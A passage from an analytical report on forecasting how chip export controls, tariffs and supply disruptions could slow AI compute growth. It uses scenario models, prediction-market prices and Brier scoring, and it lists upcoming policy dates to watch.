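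The group's estimates for a different measure show why this matters. Amodei also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait postpones automation more than a six-week training delay does because it recurs with every model and keeps the best AI out of research.

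The project favours pausing AI research and has an interest in showing that Anthropic's delay is too small, although it gives the company credit for the waiting period. Its estimate could also be too low if progress depends on algorithms that only appear in larger training runs. In that case, delaying the largest run would hold back research as well, and could slow progress by close to six weeks.

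A government order that made Anthropic switch off all its research chips for six weeks would have a much larger effect, setting its research back by close to six weeks at first. The Whitfill model implies that Anthropic would recover part of the loss over the following months, because the undiscovered ideas would still be there to find and its compute would have kept growing.

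## Writing the forecast with probabilities, and updating it

An estimate of how far a chip policy would set AI back is of little use without the probability of that policy. Forecasters can assume that today's rules continue, or write a few scenarios and give each a probability. They can also model new measures as starting and ending at random, at rates that can differ between calm and volatile periods.

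### Assuming that current rules continue

The main official projections in the United States assume that today's rules continue. A statute bars the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, from forecasting new laws. CBO also does not try to predict court rulings or unusual decisions by the executive branch, and it includes a policy change in its projections only after the administration takes "clear, official, and public action" (CBO, 2026).

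Projections that followed this convention missed tariff revenue twice in thirteen months, first too low and then too high. In January 2025 CBO projected roughly $80 billion of customs duties for the fiscal year, and the government collected $195 billion. That projection missed by 59%, compared with an average of 9% for CBO's earlier projections of customs duties. In February 2026 CBO assumed that the IEEPA tariffs would continue, but the Supreme Court ended them on February 20. By August CBO expected the year's duties to fall $250 billion (60%) below its February figure, according to Fortune (2026). Refunds widened the gap. In July the government refunded $36 billion and collected only $26 billion in new duties, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026).

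CBO's January 2025 projection was much more accurate for the rest of the budget. Excluding customs duties, it missed the year's deficit by only $13 billion. Policy also didn't cause every error in the tariff estimates. CBO cut its estimate of tariff revenue through 2035 from $3.3 trillion to $2.5 trillion between August and November 2025, and CRFB's *CBO's New Projections Show $1 Trillion Less in Tariff Savings* (2025) attributes only a third of the cut to changes in policy. The rest came from better methods and newer data.

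The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, also assumes that laws will not change and that any measure with an end date will expire. This produces errors in a predictable direction. EIA acknowledges in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) that it kept underestimating renewable energy because Congress extended the tax credits for wind and solar power several times. Rapidly falling costs added to the error.

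EIA (2025) concedes that policy rarely stays the same for long, but argues that analysts need a fixed reference point to measure a new policy's effects. In 2026 the agency renamed its main projection from "Reference case" to "Counterfactual Baseline", according to Synapse Energy Economics' *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy*. The baseline keeps a 2024 limit on power plants' carbon emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency has proposed to repeal, and a separate case drops it. EIA's *AEO2026 Narrative* (2026) calls the full set of cases "alternative futures analysis, not a set of predictions".

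For chips, a strict projection of this kind, made on 5 December 2026, would keep the data-centre exemption indefinitely and bring back the 50% affiliates rule on 10 January, when its suspension ends. Washington has already extended that suspension once, so the rule's scheduled return resembles the scheduled expiry of the wind and solar credits. The convention works as a forecast for a few weeks, and as a point of comparison for longer. A forecast for the year made this way in January 2025 would have had the AI Diffusion Rule fully in force from May.

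### Scenarios, jumps and regimes

Named scenarios suit a period in which a few identifiable decisions matter most, such as the months around the end of the US-China truce. Their probabilities must add up to 100%, and it helps if each scenario changes only one thing. CRFB (2026) changed several at once in its alternative to CBO's February 2026 projections, in which federal debt reached 131% of GDP by 2036 instead of 120%. It assumed that the Supreme Court would strike down the IEEPA tariffs and that Congress would extend temporary tax provisions and revive health-insurance subsidies. The court struck down the tariffs later that month, but the combined figure does not show how many of the 11 extra percentage points came from that ruling.

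Modeling policy as random jumps works better for forecasts one to three years ahead, when many measures are possible and no single one dominates. Suppose new measures arrive at a rate of *a* per month and end at the reversal rate λ. The chance that a measure is in force after *t* months is then *a*/(*a* + λ) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + λ)*t*)). If *a* is 3% and λ is 11%, the chance is 17% after a year and levels off at 21%. The forecaster does not have to guess which measure it will be, which is an advantage because few people in early 2025 expected letters to the makers of chip-design software.

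A regime model has one set of rates for calm periods, another for volatile ones, and a monthly chance of moving between them. The record since 2018 fits this model. Eight major tightening measures took effect from 2018 through 2024, or one every ten and a half months. Nine have taken effect in the 23 months since, or about one every two and a half months, and the government has also reversed measures much faster.

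This model is most useful for forecasts that run past January 2029, when a new president takes office. Its weakness is that the record contains only one switch, so forecasters have to use judgement to estimate the chance of another. If the volatile period had a 2% chance of ending each month, it would have a 78% chance of lasting another year and a 48% chance of lasting another three years.

### A worked example

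The probabilities and cut sizes in this example are assumptions. With no new shock, compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, so deliveries equal 2.3 times the starting stock. A 10% cut in deliveries reduces growth to 3.07-fold (1 + 2.3 × 0.9), and a 60% cut reduces it to 1.92-fold.

| Case | Assumed probability | Growth in a year | Below baseline | Days behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new shock | 67% | 3.30-fold | 0% | 0 |
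| Tariffs cut deliveries by 10% | 30% | 3.07-fold | 7% | 22 |
| Severe disruption cuts deliveries by 60% | 3% | 1.92-fold | 42% | 166 |
| Weighted mean | | 3.19-fold | 3% | 12 |

The mean falls by only 3%, although the severe case is 42% below the baseline. The severe case has a 3% chance but accounts for 38% of the expected loss, so the result depends heavily on that probability, which has the least evidence behind it. None of the 17 measures since 2018 came close to cutting world deliveries by 60%. A disruption of that size would probably take a blockade of Taiwan or an embargo on memory or chip-making tools, so forecasters can't estimate its probability by counting past rules.

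The tariff case is pessimistic for 2027. While memory is in short supply, a 25% tariff without exemptions would more plausibly reduce American data-centre building by 4% to 8%, and world deliveries by less. If the baseline is 2.5-fold growth, which fits recent data better, the same cuts give a mean of 2.43-fold growth and a worst case 36% below the baseline.

Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that converts any path of compute, in operations or dollars, into a path for the time horizon. Forecasters should run each case through it separately. The tool assumes that a delay in compute delays AI progress by the same amount. If AI progress is delayed by only half as much, the delays in the table shrink to 11 and 83 days.

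### How duration changes the result

In the table, each cut lasts all year. An early reversal avoids most of the loss, because deliveries grow during the year and only 21% of them come in the first four months. The next table applies the 60% cut from the first day, on the assumption that the blocked chips are never made.

| The cut lasts | Growth in a year | Below baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.17-fold | 4% |
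| 4 months | 3.01-fold | 9% |
| 6 months | 2.81-fold | 15% |
| 10 months | 2.28-fold | 31% |
| 12 months | 1.92-fold | 42% |

If factories keep making the chips and ship them as soon as the measure ends, compute catches up and the loss is only a delay.

With an 11% monthly reversal rate, growth in the severe case averages 2.63-fold, 20% below the baseline. With the 4.6% rate for the whole period since 2018, it averages 2.30-fold, 30% below the baseline. Applying the 11% rate to both kinds of cut raises the overall mean from 3.19-fold to 3.25-fold. It also lowers the chance that the severe cut lasts all year from 3% to 0.8%, though growth would still be 42% below the baseline if that happened.

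The reversal rate describes how often Washington retreats from its own measures, so it is little help in forecasting a war or a Chinese embargo. Supply can also stay low after a rule is lifted, as it did with the H200. A four-month ban causes a 9% loss if supply recovers as soon as the ban ends, but a 31% loss, the same as a ten-month ban, if supply takes another six months to start recovering.

### Errors that distort the range

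The easiest mistake is to count policy twice, because the 3.3-fold trend already includes some of its effects. In the example, shocks remove 4.8% of deliveries on average. If the years used to estimate the trend had losses of that size, growth without them would have been 3.42-fold, and subtracting the expected loss gives 3.3 again, not 3.19. The probabilities should cover only shocks that are larger or more frequent than those in the trend. The same applies to a range based on past forecast errors, which already includes past policy surprises.

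Policy adds uncertainty to the world forecast almost entirely on the downside. Adding and subtracting 10% would give a range of 2.97 to 3.63, but reaching 3.63 would take 14% more deliveries, which no executive action can produce in a year when memory is in short supply. For China, policy adds uncertainty on both sides, because Beijing could admit the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

Treating linked measures as independent can distort a forecast even more. Suppose the truce has a 20% chance of collapsing, and a collapse would bring back the affiliates rule, bring back China's wider rare-earth controls and end the H200 licences. If all three depend only on the truce, the chance that all three happen is 20%, and so is the chance that at least one does. Treating them as three independent 20% chances would give 0.8% for all three and 49% for at least one.

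Finally, a median can hide the tail. In the example the median is 3.3, the same as the baseline, so a forecaster who quotes only the median appears to expect no effect from policy. The 90% interval, 3.07 to 3.30, also leaves out the severe case, which has only a 3% chance. The forecast should state that case and its probability separately.

### Prediction markets and forecasting surveys

Forecasters can take some probabilities from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. A price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. The Supreme Court's tariff case was the best test of these markets on trade policy. In September and October 2025, traders on Polymarket gave the government a 40% to 50% chance of winning. After the oral argument on 5 November, they gave it about 25%.

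Adler's *One Question, Two Tariffs* reports that by early February 2026, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) put the chance that the government would lose at about 80%, while Polymarket's price implied a chance in the mid-70s. A report by Kalshi, a rival prediction market, put it at 72%. All three correctly favored a government loss, and legal commentators mostly agreed.

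Adler, who writes questions for the forecasting company Good Judgment, is more interested in how Polymarket worded its contract. The court was judging two sets of tariffs with different legal justifications, and it could have upheld one and struck down the other. Good Judgment asked about each set separately, but Polymarket used a single contract on "Trump's tariffs", which would have been hard to settle after a split ruling.

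The questions about chips show how much the wording matters:

- Robinhood's *Will Trump impose semiconductor tariffs in 2025* lists a contract at one cent, or a 1% chance. No chip tariff took effect that year, so the price was right, but one did on 15 January 2026. Anyone who read the price as the chance of a chip tariff, without the deadline, would have been wrong within about two weeks. The contract also excluded any tariff that came with exemptions for particular countries.
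- Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed*, from a forecasting website, asked whether Washington would permit such exports to China before 14 March 2026. The answer was no. But the question concerned permission, which did not guarantee shipments even for the H200.
- Prediction Hunt's *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%* found Kalshi at 24% and Polymarket at 34% on chip-export legislation. Such a gap may come from thin trading or different contract terms, so averaging the two prices is safer than choosing one.

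Prediction markets also often don't cover the questions that matter most. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, gives the example of whether selling American chips to China would help China win the AI race. That question can't be resolved by a set date, but traders could bet on parts of it, such as Nvidia's reported revenue from China in a given quarter.

AI systems can now answer many such questions cheaply. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts as an open problem for AI, and a chip forecast consists largely of these, such as how many chips China will lose if the truce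 ends in January. For now, the forecaster has to check the AI's reasoning on conditional questions step by step.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the tariff ruling, the superforecasters' 80% scored (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04, a 75% forecast scored 0.0625, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If the government had won, the 80% forecast would have scored 0.64 and the 75% forecast 0.5625. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

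You can't tell from a single question which of two forecasters is better. If events like this one happen 80% of the time, someone who always says 80% beats someone who always says 75% by an average of only 0.0025 in Brier score per question. Luck shifts that difference by about 0.04 on each question, so it would take about 1,000 questions to tell the two apart reliably. Chip policy doesn't produce that many, so it is better to judge forecasters on their record across many kinds of policy.

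The Brier score also penalizes forecasters too little for nearly ruling out a rare disaster that then happens. If the severe disruption happened, a forecaster who had given it a 3% chance would score 0.94 and one who had given it 0.1% would score 0.998, almost the same. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It would give these forecasters 3.5 and 6.9, so it is the better choice for a forecast that includes rare, severe outcomes.

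### Whether policy risk made forecasters too cautious

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI, expected faster progress than most, but still forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July.

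Todd blames two mistakes for the early misses. Todd assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend. Todd also misread progress on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake involved tariffs or export controls.

Fear of policy could not have caused errors this large. A forecaster certain of the severe disruption in the example would have pushed their forecast of AI progress back by at most five and a half months. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than three years late, so even extreme pessimism about policy would explain less than a sixth of the error. Policy worries did mislead people about investment. In April 2025, for example, some predicted that tariffs would freeze AI spending.

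Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI found that median forecasts of AI benchmarks for the end of 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, forecasters predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The large misses came later, as progress accelerated. Some forecasts were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

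A forecaster should therefore correct the trend before subtracting anything for policy. If the trend is too slow, subtracting for policy makes the forecast less accurate. But Todd's results are no evidence that the estimated tail risk is too high. If a severe disruption has a 3% chance each year, there is a more than 95% chance that 18 months will pass without one.

### Updating on dated signals

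Several decisions over the next three months could change the forecast.

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress sits | Whether members reintroduce the House bill on remote access, which lapses if the Senate has not passed it |
| 5 January | Last day to ask for changes to the proposed Section 301 tariff list | Requests covering power and cooling parts |
| 10 January | Truce and affiliates-rule suspension end | An extension, and its length |
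| 19 January | Comments on the remote-access rule close | Objections from American cloud companies and allied governments |
| 25 January | Hearing on the Section 301 tariffs | A start date, and whether chips stay exempt |
| 27 January | China's suspension of its metals ban ends | An extension |
| 17 February | Licence deadline for data centres already serving Chinese customers | Refusals, and cancelled rental contracts |
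| Late February | Nvidia usually reports results | Revenue from H200s in China |
| No date | Review of the chip tariff | Whether the data-centre exemption survives |

Most of these dates are weaker signals than they appear. The remote-access rule is already in force, so nothing changes when comments close. The comments will mainly show which parts BIS might revise. Morrison Foerster advises companies to focus on the size of the threshold and how the rule adds up linked data centres. The rule also gives some shipments already under way a conditional 30-day grace period, so December trade data may still look normal.

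How much a signal should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the signal is under one outcome than under the other. Suppose the truce has a 20% chance of collapsing, which is odds of 1 to 4. The chance that no extension has been announced by 5 January might be 95% if the truce is about to collapse and 80% if it is about to be renewed. Both figures are assumptions, but China and the United States extended their measures at the last moment in November, so silence should be common either way. Multiplying the odds by 95/80 raises the chance of collapse only to 23%. If Beijing instead cancelled talks, and this was ten times as likely before a collapse as before a renewal, the chance would rise to 71%.

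Measures without a date need different treatment, because each month without action is evidence that they may never come. The second phase of the chip tariff, for example, is still unannounced. Suppose that in July a forecaster saw a 50% chance that the administration intended to act and assumed that, if so, it would act at a rate of 15% a month. Five months without action would lower the chance that it intends to act to 32%. Lutnick's statement in September that a "targeted" tariff was on its way should raise that chance again, though by less than a signed proclamation would.
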